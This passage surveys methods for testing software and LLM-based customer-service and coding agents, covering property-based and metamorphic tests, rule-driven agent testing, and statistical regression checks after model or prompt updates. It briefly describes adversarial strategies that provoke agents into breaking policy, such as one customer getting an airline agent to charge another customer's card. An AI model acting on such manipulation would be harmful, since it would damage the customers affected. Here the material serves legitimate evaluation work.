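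In all four cases, the choice of inputs determined the result. One program calculated Fibonacci numbers too slowly. The property-based test tried values up to 100 and timed out, while the examples stopped at 35. The property checked only that the result was never negative, so the test found the fault only because it tried larger inputs. Another program handled zero and negative numbers wrongly. The examples included 0, -1 and -7, but every generator started at 1, so the property-based tests missed the fault.

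Claude also made mistakes in the tests. The researchers discarded 48 of the 468 examples and 7 of the 146 property-based tests before counting. An example needs an exact expected answer, which gives its author more chances to be wrong. A tester who did not already know the right answers would have had to investigate many of these mistakes as possible bugs.

In *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics*, Bauer, Glock and Pinzger (2026) automatically generated both kinds of test for Java programs. Their tool, EvoSuite-PBT, analyzes code using symbols in place of actual values. For each path through the code, it derives the condition for taking that path and a formula for the result, then combines them into a property. Suppose a banking program rejects any withdrawal larger than the balance. Fixed tests that withdraw 50 and 150 from a balance of 100 run both branches,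 but they still pass if somebody changes "larger than" to "at least". EvoSuite-PBT generates a separate property for withdrawals that exactly equal the balance, and that property fails after the change.

On EqBench, a collection of small arithmetic programs, the suites from EvoSuite-PBT detected 63.8% of the planted faults. EvoSuite, an existing tool that writes only fixed tests, detected 55.2%. Both sets of tests ran about 98% of the fault locations, so the gain came from testing the same code more thoroughly. On 11 real projects, however, EvoSuite-PBT detected fewer faults than EvoSuite (48.6% against 50.9%).

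The second result is weak evidence against properties, because EvoSuite-PBT produced a usable property for only 2.8% of the methods (individual functions) in those projects. Most of the methods used kinds of data that it could not handle. Nearly all the properties it wrote failed a trial run, usually because their generators could not produce valid text. The tool also writes fixed tests for its suites, and it sometimes crashed or ran out of time while doing so. Six small parts of the projects accounted for more than the whole deficit, and according to the logs, test generation failed in five of them.

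Both tools treat a program's current behaviour as correct, so their tests can detect later changes but not existing faults. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues looked for existing faults in programs written by language models. Of the programs that had passed their unit tests, 2.8% to 15.3% failed a property-based test also written by a model. On one benchmark, 3.6% to 7.4% failed even after passing a further, private set of tests.

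This design starts with programs that had passed the fixed tests, so it can show only what property checks add. It cannot count faults that fixed tests find and property checks miss. Of the failures the researchers checked by hand, 26% exposed bugs in the benchmark's own reference solutions, so a failure did not always mean that only the model's program was wrong.

### Labelled answers and metamorphic relations

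A labelled dataset for a language model is a large set of fixed scenarios, since each input has an expected answer. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) used their tool LLMorph to compare such labels with 36 metamorphic relations. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on four language tasks. Each of about 560,000 test groups contained an original input from a labelled dataset and at least one altered version, such as a paraphrase or a copy with typing errors.

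The researchers then applied two oracles. One compared the model's answer to the original input with the label, and the other checked whether the answers to the original and altered inputs satisfied the relation. Both oracles passed in about 53% of the groups. Only the label check failed in about 27%, only the relation failed in about 11%, and both failed in about 10%. (The figures are rounded averages, so they add up to slightly more than 100%.)

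The label check rejected the original answer in about 37% of groups, and the relation failed in only about a quarter of those. A model that misinterprets a question will often misinterpret its paraphrase in the same way, and the relation holds when the two answers match, even if both are wrong.

The balance between the two oracles varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Both passed | Only the label check failed | Only the relation failed | Both failed |
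|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a text | 67% | 21% | 9% | 3% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 59% | 23% | 13% | 6% |
| Rating how positive a text is | 59% | 13% | 22% | 5% |
| Naming the relation between two things in a text | 9% | 57% | 4% | 30% |

For rating how positive a text is, the relations reported more failures than the labels did. In the last row, the label check rejected 87% of the answers, but many of those were probably acceptable. For a text about Charles I and Charles II, a model could correctly describe their relation as "son" or "successor", but the dataset may accept only one. The overall figure of 27% for faults that only labels caught is therefore probably too high.

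The relations also raised many false alarms, as only 62% of the reviewed violations were real. If the same share applied to the 11% of groups where only the relation failed, about 7% of all groups would contain a real fault that the label check had missed. This estimate is rough because the sample gave equal weight to every combination of model, task and relation. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) reports that the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. A tester can therefore avoid much of the wasted work by trying each relation on a small sample first and dropping those that raise the most false alarms.

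Rerunning a failed test does not reliably separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran the tests behind all 99,099 violations until each had ten runs, and 28% failed every time. That share was 21% among violations that reviewers had confirmed as real and 46% among false alarms caused by a badly altered input. For example, one alteration misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile. If a model can't recognise the word, its answer will differ from its answer to the original question on every run, even though the fault lies in the test.

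The comparison also favours the relations, because the labels covered only the original inputs. Suppose a model correctly rates a review as positive, then rates a paraphrase of it as negative. The relation catches the error, but so would the label if the tester applied it to the paraphrase. When two answers should match and don't, at least one is wrong. For relations that require matching answers, which were the majority, a tester with labels could have found the same real faults by running the altered inputs and comparing every answer with the label. The relations' advantage is that they also work on unlabelled inputs.

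All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models would probably fail less often. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, violated the relation in 14% of its test groups, compared with 21% for Hermes 2.

### Hand-written tasks and mined rules

The $\tau^2$-bench benchmark contains 278 hand-written tasks: 50 for an airline agent, 114 for a retail agent, and 114 for a telecoms agent whose customers also operate a simulated phone. Each task is a fixed scenario, although the simulated customer's exact words can vary. The score depends mainly on the final database, along with a few required actions.

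Quan and colleagues compared these tasks with AgenTest, their tool for testing an agent one rule at a time. AgenTest collected 369 rules from the agents' instructions, the tool definitions and a language model's general knowledge, then split them into 551 narrower rules, each for one situation. For example, it split the airline's cancellation rule into four rules for cases where the agent may cancel and two for cases where it must not.

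Two of the researchers checked the narrower rules and found 88% of them correct. All the rules from tool definitions were correct, but only 81% of those from general knowledge were. Under one incorrect rule, the agent had to refuse post-office-box addresses, although none of the source material required this.

AgenTest was able to build tests for 504 of the rules. It tested each rule once with a simulated customer who only made the request and answered questions, then twice more, each time using one of its interaction strategies to provoke a mistake. That made 1,512 runs each for agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and agents based on Qwen-3.8-Flash. The researchers counted how many different rules the agents broke, so repeated violations of the same rule counted once.

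| Tests | Rules broken, DeepSeek | Rules broken, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 278 hand-written tasks, one run each | 5 | 8 |
| AgenTest, average for 278 of its runs | 20.3 | 27.7 |
| AgenTest, all 1,512 runs | 89 | 121 |

The full AgenTest results come from more than five times as many runs as the hand-written tasks, so the average for 278 runs is the fairer comparison. The researchers calculated that average by drawing runs at random from all three rounds, and two-thirds of those runs used a strategy. A tester who stopped AgenTest after 278 runs would get a different result, because the first 504 runs used no strategy. Those 504 runs exposed only six broken rules on DeepSeek, so the first 278 would have exposed about three, fewer than the five from the hand-written tasks.

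A tester could avoid this slow start by using strategies from the first run. Choosing strategies by their past success added little. The agents broke 89 rules when the researchers chose strategies this way and 84 when they chose them at random.

The full method exposed violations of 89 rules, compared with six without strategies. This difference somewhat overstates the strategies' effect, because the version without them had only a third as many runs. But even if two more rounds without strategies had each exposed violations of six new rules, the total would have been only 18. The share of runs that exposed a violation was 7.7% for the full method and 1.2% without strategies.

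The counting method also favours AgenTest, because a fault counts only if it breaks a rule on AgenTest's own list. On DeepSeek, the benchmark marked 28 of the hand-written tasks as failed, but reviewers confirmed a broken rule in only seven. Some of the other 21 may have been errors in the benchmark or the simulated customer. Others may have been real faults that no rule on the list covers, such as booking the wrong flight.

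Two researchers read every AgenTest run, so false alarms did not inflate its totals. On DeepSeek, its oracle reported 195 violations, and the researchers confirmed 161 (82.6%). For the hand-written tasks, they read only the runs that the benchmark had marked as failures, so they did not count rules that agents broke in runs that received a full score.

Whether every broken rule counts as a fault also depends on who is responsible for the agent. Neither the instructions nor the tool definitions stated 45 of the 89 rules broken on DeepSeek and 44 of the 121 broken on Qwen. Quan and colleagues still count these violations as defects of the agent as a whole, since the business would not accept the behaviour and could fix it by changing the instructions or tools. A company choosing between two models might reasonably leave them out, because a model cannot be expected to know every unwritten rule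 of a business.

### How much of the gap comes from the oracle

Applying two oracles to the same recorded runs removes any difference in inputs. Sharma and colleagues did this with AgentPex, which checks a trace against rules from the agent's instructions. Among 58 runs in which an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a perfect outcome score on $\tau^2$-bench, AgentPex reported at least one broken procedural rule in 48, or 83%.

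Many of these violations were minor. AgentPex reported 723 violations across all the Claude runs, including those with lower scores. In 449 of them, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but a customer would hardly notice. Quan and colleagues left this rule out of their counts because their agents broke it so often, in 69% of the plain tests on DeepSeek and 32% on Qwen. The 83% figure therefore shows that the outcome score does not measure whether agents follow procedure, but it does not show that most successful runs were harmful.

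Other violations were more serious. In seven cases, an agent based on o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity. AgentPex found no such cases for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4.1. This difference did not show in the outcome scores, since all three models succeeded in roughly 40% of the selected runs.

The rule check also missed failures. AgentPex scores each run on how well the agent follows the rules about what it writes. With a cut-off of 65 out of 100, that score flagged only 48% of the runs that had failed on outcome. An agent can follow every rule about its messages and still leave the wrong booking in the database, and the conversation may not reveal the error.

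An outcome oracle can also give the wrong verdict. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found tasks in the original $\tau$-bench whose definitions omitted legitimate ways to complete them. It also found runs that succeeded only because of quirks in the simulated customer.

These findings help to explain why AgenTest exposed more broken rules than the hand-written tasks. In about 60% of the AgenTest runs with a violation, the final database alone did not reveal it. If AgenTest had checked only the final database, its average for 278 runs might have fallen from 20.3 broken rules to about 8 on DeepSeek, and from 27.7 to about 11 on Qwen. The hand-written tasks exposed 5 on DeepSeek and 8 on Qwen. On this estimate, about four-fifths of the gap is due to AgenTest's oracle, which checks more than the final database.

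That estimate is probably too high, because a scenario's expected result can reveal some of these violations. If mia_li_3668 persuades the airline agent to cancel Chen Jackson's trip, the final database looks the same as if Chen Jackson had cancelled it. But a tester who wrote a scenario about mia_li_3668's request would expect the booking to remain, so the final database would not match the expected one. If scenarios like this caught every violation that changed the database, AgenTest's averages would be about 12 and 17, and the oracle would account for only about half of the gap. Both estimates assume that what is true of the runs is also true of the rules they broke, which may not hold exactly.

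Different oracles also found different bugs in mobile apps. *PropGen* (2026) generated properties for apps and found 25 new bugs. Earlier testing tools found only three of those, along with ten that the properties missed. Those tools did not run fixed scenarios, but each mostly found the type of bug its oracle could recognise. All the bugs from one tool were errors in handling data, while another found mainly display errors. Running any of these tools for longer would probably have found more bugs of the same type.

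### Situations that a test has to create

An oracle cannot report a violation that no test triggers. Of the methods Quan and colleagues compared, only AgenTest exposed agents that acted on another customer's property. In their example, Alice asks the airline agent to add a checked bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success.

Agents running on DeepSeek broke nine rules of this kind and those running on Qwen broke ten, all in the airline and telecoms domains. The retail agent, whose policy requires it to refuse requests about other users, broke none. Nearly all of the broken rules were unwritten, so a tester who wrote scenarios by reading the instructions might never have thought of the Alice and Bob case. Once someone has thought of the rule, a single fixed scenario is enough to test it, so the rule was more useful here for suggesting a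 situation than for generating hundreds of inputs.

AgenTest missed other faults because it tests one rule at a time. Quan and colleagues also ran IntellAgent and MANTRA, two other tools that generate tests for agents. Together with the hand-written tasks, these exposed 26 broken rules on DeepSeek and 49 on Qwen. AgenTest missed 20 of those on DeepSeek and 25 on Qwen. The hand-written tasks exposed no more than five broken rules on DeepSeek and eight on Qwen, so IntellAgent and MANTRA together found most of the rules that AgenTest missed.

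AgenTest had tested all of these rules without finding a violation. Most of the violations arose in long tasks with several goals, such as booking a flight and asking for compensation in the same conversation. An agent may handle each request correctly when it comes alone but lose track of a rule when it must handle both.

Chance may explain some of the misses, because AgenTest tested each rule only three times. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of conversations, three independent runs will all miss it 73% of the time.

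A generator could combine rules, as Quan and colleagues suggest, but it could not try every combination. The 551 rules form about 51,000 pairs within the three domains, and some faults may appear only when a customer has three or more goals. A person writing a long scenario can use what they know about which requests customers actually make together. A generator could then vary that scenario by changing the order of the requests or when the customer mentions each one.

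### Runs and human work

More runs would probably have widened AgenTest's lead. On DeepSeek, it exposed an average of 20.3 broken rules in 278 runs, 45.2 in 660 and 89 in 1,512. Each newly broken rule took about 14 runs to find up to 278 runs, and about 19 between 660 and 1,512. New violations were becoming rarer but still appearing, so 89 is the count for 1,512 runs and not an estimate of how many rules the agents would break.

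A fixed set of tasks cannot grow in this way. Running the 278 tasks again may expose faults that appear only in some runs, but new situations require new tasks. Writing them takes a lot of work, because someone must also decide what counts as success. The 93 $\tau^2$-bench tasks that Sharma and colleagues used had 1,145 human-written criteria, about 12 per task.

The rule-driven tests also needed human work. Quan and colleagues wrote the 67 interaction strategies by hand, though other testers could reuse them for new agents. Two people also read all 1,512 DeepSeek runs to measure the oracle's accuracy, which took much more time than an ordinary tester would spend on checking. A tester who read only the 195 reported violations would have missed very few real violations.

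Automatic checks are cheap compared with human review. Checking one run with AgentPex cost about two cents and took a little over two minutes of processing, so checking 1,512 runs would cost about $29. A person who spent five minutes reading each of the 195 reports would need about 16 hours. For a team that already has an agent and a simulated customer, the main expense of a larger search may therefore be the staff time needed to decide which reports are real.

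## Retesting after a model, prompt or tool changes

A fault count describes one version of a system. If developers replace the airline agent's model, edit its policy document or rewrite its cancellation tool, earlier passes are no longer good evidence of how the agent behaves. In ordinary code, a developer who edits the baggage routine can often show that cancellations never use it, and skip the cancellation tests. That reasoning fails for a language model because the same model handles every request, so a new sentence about baggage in its prompt can change how it handles cancellations.

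The retesting procedure is the same whichever part changed:

1. Before the change, run the old version and save its results and traces, along with the model's exact version, the prompt and the tool code.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same inputs.
3. Count the inputs that went from fail to pass and, separately, those that went from pass to fail.
4. Check the properties on newly generated inputs, because developers have probably tuned the system to the saved ones.
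5. Accept the new version or roll back to the old one, using criteria written down before the runs.

A tester who saves full traces can later check the old version's behaviour against a new property. Providers eventually retire old models, and the traces may then be the only record of what the old model did. Changing one component at a time also makes failures easier to diagnose. If the model and the prompt change together and a scenario fails, the tester has to run the new model with the old prompt and the old model with the new prompt to find the cause.

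### Counting changes in both directions

Suppose the old version of the airline agent passes 800 of 1,000 scenarios and the new version passes 820. The average has risen by two points, but the paired results show more:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 760 | 40 |
| Old version fails | 60 | 140 |

The update fixed 60 scenarios and broke 40. A team that looked only at the averages would not know about the 40.

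McNemar's test uses these counts to check whether the average really changed. It ignores the 900 scenarios with the same result under both versions. If the update made no difference overall, each of the other 100 would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. With $b$ scenarios newly right and $c$ newly wrong, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4.0.$$

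Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so this result is just significant at the usual 5% level. But the formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation from coin tosses gives a probability of 5.7%, just above that level, so the evidence for an improvement is borderline. Pairing still helps a good deal, because comparing 80% with 82% as if they came from separate sets of scenarios would give a probability of about 25%.

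The strength of the evidence depends on how many scenarios changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. If the update had fixed 25 scenarios and broken five, the average would also have risen by two points, but chance alone would produce such a lopsided split in only about one in 3,000 updates.

McNemar's test checks only whether the overall pass rate changed. If the update had fixed 50 scenarios and broken 50, the statistic would be zero, even though customers in 50 situations would get worse service. The test also gives every scenario equal weight. The airline should reject an agent that cancels one trip belonging to the wrong customer, even if it also writes 60 clearer replies and so improves on average.

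### Regressions that are only noise

An agent can pass a scenario today and fail it tomorrow without any change to the system. Suppose the old version has a 50% chance of passing each of 160 of the 1,000 scenarios and always gets the same result on the other 840. If the tester ran this version twice, about 40 scenarios would go from fail to pass and about 40 from pass to fail, so all 40 regressions in the example could be noise.

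Running the old version twice shows how many results to expect to change from randomness alone. The tester can then rerun the 40 newly failed scenarios on both versions, perhaps ten times each. If the old version passes one of them all ten times and the new version passes it three times, the new version is very probably worse at that scenario, since chance would produce such a large gap only about three times in 1,000. The tester should count only the new runs. The original runs are biased because the tester chose these scenarios for having passed on the old version and failed on the new one.

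Deciding after each run whether to continue can reduce the number of runs. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s, works this way. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the agent still passes 95% of the time or has dropped to 85%. The test keeps a score that starts at zero. A pass changes it by $\ln(0.85/0.95)$, or about $-0.11$, and a failure by $\ln(0.15/0.05)$, or about $+1.10$. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good version and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one, they reject the version when the score reaches 2.89 and accept it when the score falls to $-2.25$. Three failures in a row at the start lead to rejection, and 21 passes in a row lead to acceptance. An agent that still passes 95% of the time needs about 40 runs on average, compared with almost 80 if the tester fixes the number in advance.

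*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds this test into a tool with three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. The third is useful because ten runs often provide too little evidence for either a pass or a fail.

*AgentAssay*'s main experiment measures how often a tool detects changes in an agent's behaviour, not how often it detects regressions. Bhardwaj reports that comparing "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise features of a trace such as its length and steps, detected changes 86% of the time, while pass/fail tests detected none. But he didn't make the agents worse in these experiments, and they passed every run, so the pass/fail tests were right to report no regression. Many of the changes that the fingerprints detected may be harmless. Experiments with deliberate regressions were still in preparation. The reported 78% reduction in runs is also a best case for accepting a version,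 because a sequential test needs the fewest runs to accept when every run passes.

### Grouping scenarios into slices

A single scenario is a noisy signal and the overall average hides too much, so testers often group related scenarios into slices and compare the versions within each slice. For the airline, the 100 changed scenarios might fall as follows:

| Slice | Scenarios | Newly right | Newly wrong |
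|---|---|---|---|
| Changing flights | 400 | 31 | 9 |
| Cancelling an unflown trip | 350 | 24 | 10 |
| Bags and passengers | 200 | 4 | 6 |
| Partly flown trips | 50 | 1 | 15 |

The update improves the handling of common requests but worsens the handling of partly flown trips. A split of 15 to one would arise by chance about once in 2,000 updates, so this regression is real even after allowing for the tester having looked at four slices. The split of six to four for bags and passengers is not evidence of a real change. The tester should choose the slices before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough groupings afterwards will find one that looks bad.

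Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, form slices automatically. They studied an agent that repairs reported faults in software, using 500 repair tasks from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. A search algorithm groups tasks on which the old version worked in a similar way and mostly had the same result. Slices contained between five and 19 tasks. Muse and colleagues then compared the versions before and after four changes:

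| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Prompt: new instructions for submitting a repair | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Prompt: new format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes raised the average, but all four made some slices worse. The third row shows how much a small edit can matter. The agent's developers had mainly renamed the command for submitting a finished repair and told the agent to stop working after using it.

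The last column probably overstates the damage. Muse and colleagues count a slice as worse if even one more of its tasks fails, and they don't test whether chance could explain the difference. The way they build slices adds to the problem, because many contain only tasks that the old version solved and so can't improve. If such a slice has ten tasks and an unchanged agent solves each of them 95% of the time, at least one will fail in 40% of reruns.

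*CASPER* also saves runs by trying a few tasks from each slice on the new version and ranking the slices by how likely they are to have become worse. Muse and colleagues scored the ranking by how early the worse slices appeared. With one task per slice, or 52 runs instead of 500, it scored 8% to 34% better than a random order, depending on the change. With four per slice, it scored 37% to 46% better. For these tests, they removed slices until half of the remainder had become worse, so the figures don't show how many slices a tester would investigate needlessly after an update like the one from Sonnet to Opus, where only seven of 52 slices had become worse.

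### What updates break

Agents often do sensible things without being told to, and an update can make them stop. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For example, a travel adviser should warn about bad weather. Each prompt stated only half of the requirements for its task. A program or a language-model judge checked every output against both the stated and unstated requirements, and the judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

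The models met 41.1% of the unstated requirements in at least 98% of outputs. A developer who saw such results might reasonably conclude that the prompt needs no further instructions. The researchers then compared performance across three versions of GPT-4o and across three versions of Llama 3. Performance fell in 22.9% of the combinations of update, prompt and requirement. When the prompt left a requirement unstated, performance on it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that a reader could skim. Some of the smaller falls may be noise, since each task had only about 100 test inputs.

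Yang and colleagues found that adding more requirements to a prompt could reduce accuracy on the stated requirements by 19%. They used models from 2024, and newer ones follow long instructions better, but developers still can't state a requirement they haven't thought of. A model that follows the airline's unwritten ownership rule today may stop after an update. A property check on ownership would detect that whether or not the prompt mentions the rule, so unstated requirements are a good place to look for new properties.

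An update can also affect the oracle. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studied language models that judge how relevant a passage is to a search query. It kept the judging prompts fixed and replaced the model with later versions from the same family. On one set of passages, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered the share of grades that exactly matched those of human assessors from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt. With a different prompt, the same update raised it from 39.0% to 45.1%. Knowing the model's general ability would not have been enough to predict whether agreement would rise or fall.

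Some models used as judges improved on average but made mistakes on cases that their older versions had graded correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but it wrongly graded 5.7% of the cases that the older version had graded correctly. According to Yu and colleagues, the newer models sometimes applied a criterion too strictly, gave one aspect too much weight or merely matched keywords.

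If an airline updated its agent and its judge on the same day, a fall in the score could come from either. The tester should therefore use the same judge for both versions of the agent. When the judge needs an update, the tester can rescore saved traces from earlier runs with the new judge, which shows how much of any change in the score is due to the judge.

### Updates that nobody announces

The procedure so far assumes that the tester knows about the change, but customers who use a model over the internet don't always know. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes the model provider as part of a software supply chain whose products can change without a new version number. In August 2025, for example, three faults in Anthropic's systems affected Claude Sonnet 4, and one misrouted up to 16% of requests. Between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's programs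 that ran exactly as the model returned them fell from 52% to 10%, partly because GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code. These marks are harmless to a person reading the code but break a system that runs it directly.

Many providers let customers request a dated version of a model, which prevents an unannounced replacement. Requesting a dated version wouldn't have prevented the 2025 problems, which arose in the systems that run the model. Customers therefore also need to test a model that is supposed to have stayed the same.

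Chishti and colleagues recommend that customers write down what their system needs from a model, group their tests by type of risk and set a separate threshold for each group. A company that generates code might require 95% of its database programs to pass their tests, all of its structured output to have the right format, and none of its code to contain a known security fault. If a group misses its threshold, someone must review the update before the company adopts it. Like slices, separate thresholds prevent a gain in one group from hiding a loss in another.

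Their own trial was small, with 25 prompts run by hand on seven Claude models, three to five times each. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next, which they took as a possible sign of an unannounced update. With so few runs, ordinary randomness explains the difference just as well.

A more reliable method is to run a fixed set of scenarios every day and add up the results. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, can use the same scores as Wald's test. Each pass subtracts 0.11 from the total and each failure adds 1.10, but the total never goes below zero, so a long run of passes can't hide a later decline. Suppose the airline runs 50 test conversations a day and raises an alarm when the total reaches 7. If the agent's pass rate drops from 95% to 85%, the alarm will come after about two days on average. A smaller drop, to 92%, would take two or three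 weeks to detect. If nothing changes, a false alarm will occur less than once a year. At ten cents a conversation, the tests cost $5 a day.

The daily scenarios should include some that the agent passes only part of the time. After a moderate change to the model, the agent may still pass the scenarios it always passed, while its pass rate on the less reliable ones will often change first. The tester can also record the length of replies, the tools called and the share of badly formed tool calls, all of which change more readily than the pass rate. If any of these triggers an alarm, the tester should run the full comparison with the saved results before concluding that the agent has got worse, since a model can use different words or tools and do the job just as well.

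### Past failures and lasting contracts

Many teams retest by rerunning the cases that failed before. In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared this with tests that describe more of what a component must continue to do. They studied agents that keep a library of skills, meaning written instructions and helper code for particular jobs. The agents rewrite these skills as they meet new tasks, while the language model stays the same. A rewrite that helps with a new task can make the agent fail at an old one.

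The simpler method reruns tasks that a skill previously failed and rejects a rewrite of the skill if they still fail. It checks only whether the tasks succeed. The alternative gives each skill a lasting contract, normally with eight tests, which a language model writes from up to 64 earlier runs. Each test pairs a reworded input with a rule about what should happen. Some rules concern the final answer. Others require a step in the trace, such as removing duplicates before ranking search results, or forbid an error from an earlier run. The agent can commit a rewrite that passes all eight tests. If more than half of the tests fail on points marked as critical, the system rejects the rewrite immediately. Otherwise, the agent gets up to three attempts to repair it.

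The researchers then prepared 300 harmful edits and 300 harmless or helpful ones. The harmful edits made a skill too specialised, replaced a tool with one that only looked equivalent, or removed a necessary step.

| Method | Harmful edits accepted | Good edits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning past failures | 24% | 18% |
| Asking a language model to check each edit once | 21% | 16% |
| Lasting contracts, final answers only | 20% | 13% |
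| Lasting contracts, all rules | 11% | 8% |

Rerunning past failures missed 72 of the 300 harmful edits (24%), and the full contracts missed 33 (11%). Most of the improvement came from the rules about traces and forbidden behaviour, since contracts that checked only final answers still missed 20%. This agrees with the comparison of AgenTest and the hand-written airline tasks, where the oracle also accounted for much of the difference.

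The contracts run on saved inputs and don't search for new ones, so they are not property-based tests in the full sense. One harmful edit narrowed a skill so that it worked for only one customer, and it passed because none of the eight saved tests involved any other customer. A generator that picked customers at random would probably have caught it immediately. With 12 tests per skill, the share of such over-specialised edits that passed fell from 14% to 9%.

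Writing new tests for every edit can work as well as keeping the old ones, but it takes longer to run. When Yi and colleagues gave both approaches the same budget, agents lost 7.3 points of accuracy on old tasks when the old tests were kept and 8.9 points when new ones were written. Without the budget limit, new tests reduced the loss to 7.1 points but added 23% to the running time instead of 14%.

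It is important to keep the tests fixed while repairing a failed change. Among the skills that agents repaired and then committed, 9% had become worse on old tasks when the tests stayed the same during the repair, compared with 24% when a model that could see the repaired skill wrote new tests. A developer who changes a prompt and then adjusts the failing tests to suit the new behaviour risks the same result.

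The contracts still did better than the other methods on 150 edits that agents had actually proposed, although every method did worse on these. Yi and colleagues also replayed 204 past changes to a public collection of skills written by people, and checked which ones later needed repair. Seven of the 16 changes that the contracts would have rejected later needed repair, as did about 12 of the 171 that they would have accepted without flagging. The changes the contracts would have rejected therefore needed repair much more often, but the contracts still missed about half of all the changes that needed it.

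They did badly on faults that a single run doesn't reveal. They missed 34% of edits that left something behind to affect a later call, and 47% of those that led to an irreversible action, such as sending a message before checking it. When agents edited two to five skills together, an added check on the parts the skills shared caught only 52% to 71% of the regressions the separate contracts had missed. None of the experiments tested a change of language model, and the researchers say such a change needs its own tests.

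### Contracts whose inputs never reach the fault

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, got much worse results from contracts for tools. They turned the descriptions of 34 tools that change data in four agent benchmarks into rules such as "this tool works only on an active phone line". A checker then called most of the tools with chosen arguments and compared the data before and after each call. Such a test uses no language model, so it is quick, repeatable and a natural first check after a tool changes.

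The researchers tested the checker by planting faults in the tools. It detected 11 and missed 33. In 29 of the misses, the contract had a rule about the affected behaviour, but none of the inputs made the faulty tool behave differently from the original. The checker found five of the faults in which a tool falsely reported success, and none of the eight that broke an invariant.

The checker may be better than its 33 misses suggest, because some of the planted faults may have changed nothing that any input could reveal. The researchers had also planned to use calls recorded from real runs as inputs but had not built that part, and they think its absence may account for the 29 misses.

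The checker's false alarm rate is hard to judge from this study. None of its 25 reports about planted faults was false, but it wrongly reported two of five harmless cases that the researchers had designed to look like faults. In one, the checker used the airline's baggage tool to set the number of bags to the number already on the booking. The number correctly stayed the same, but the checker reported that the tool had not carried out the request.

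The two studies of contracts measured different things, so their miss rates of 11% and 75% don't show that contracts work better for skills than for tools. Yi and colleagues took their inputs from real runs of each skill, and every harmful edit in their audit was known to do harm. Bellibatlu and colleagues took inputs from whatever was in the benchmark's database. A tester who wants a lower miss rate should start from recorded calls and then vary them.

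### Checking properties on fresh inputs

In the fourth step, the tester generates new inputs and runs both versions on them. Starting the generator from the same random seed gives both versions the same database and instructions for the simulated customer. The conversations will still diverge, because the customer's second message depends on the agent's first reply.

Suppose the tester generates 3,000 conversations in which half of the customers ask about somebody else's booking. The old version never makes an unauthorised change, and the new version makes one. McNemar's test can't establish a difference between the versions from a split of one to zero, but the airline should still reject the new version, because a single violation refutes a property that should never fail. If further runs showed that the old version sometimes does the same, the fault would not be a regression, but the airline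 would have to fix it in both versions. For properties that allow a certain rate of failure, the tester does need to compare rates, and can use the paired counts as with scenarios.

The comparison should also include old counterexamples, but passing them proves little because the search found inputs that the old model handled badly, and a new model may have different weaknesses. The tester should therefore repeat the search on the new version. A tool such as AgenTest, which prioritises customer behaviour that has exposed violations before, should start again without the old model's record.

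The developers might accept an update only if no ownership violation occurs, no slice becomes significantly worse, and the average doesn't fall. The new airline agent fails these criteria because it handles partly flown trips significantly worse than the old one did. The developers can repair the prompt and test again, or keep the old version only for customers with such trips. To test a repair, they will need new scenarios about partly flown trips. Rolling back restores the old agent but not the bookings that the new one wrongly cancelled, so the airline should finish these tests before it lets the new version change real reservations.

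### Saved results that preserve old faults

Comparing a new version's results with the old one's assumes that the old results were right. For example, when the airline tool in $\tau^2$-bench cancels a reservation, it doesn't make the seats available again and only logs the message "Seats release not implemented!!!" The benchmark computes the expected database by running the correct actions through the same tool, so the seats are missing from both databases, the two match, and the test passes. Saving the expected database as a file would be worse, because the test that cancels reservation 4WQ150 would then start failing once somebody repaired the fault.

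Bellibatlu and colleagues demonstrated this effect in the benchmark's telecoms section. A tool that adds mobile data to a phone line should refuse if the line is suspended, but somebody had disabled the check. The researchers took 1,120 tasks that use the tool and changed each one so that the agent suspends the line first. The benchmark gave every run full marks with the faulty tool and failed every run after they repaired it. Because they built these runs to trigger the fault, and none of the benchmark's own correct solutions reaches it, the result shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

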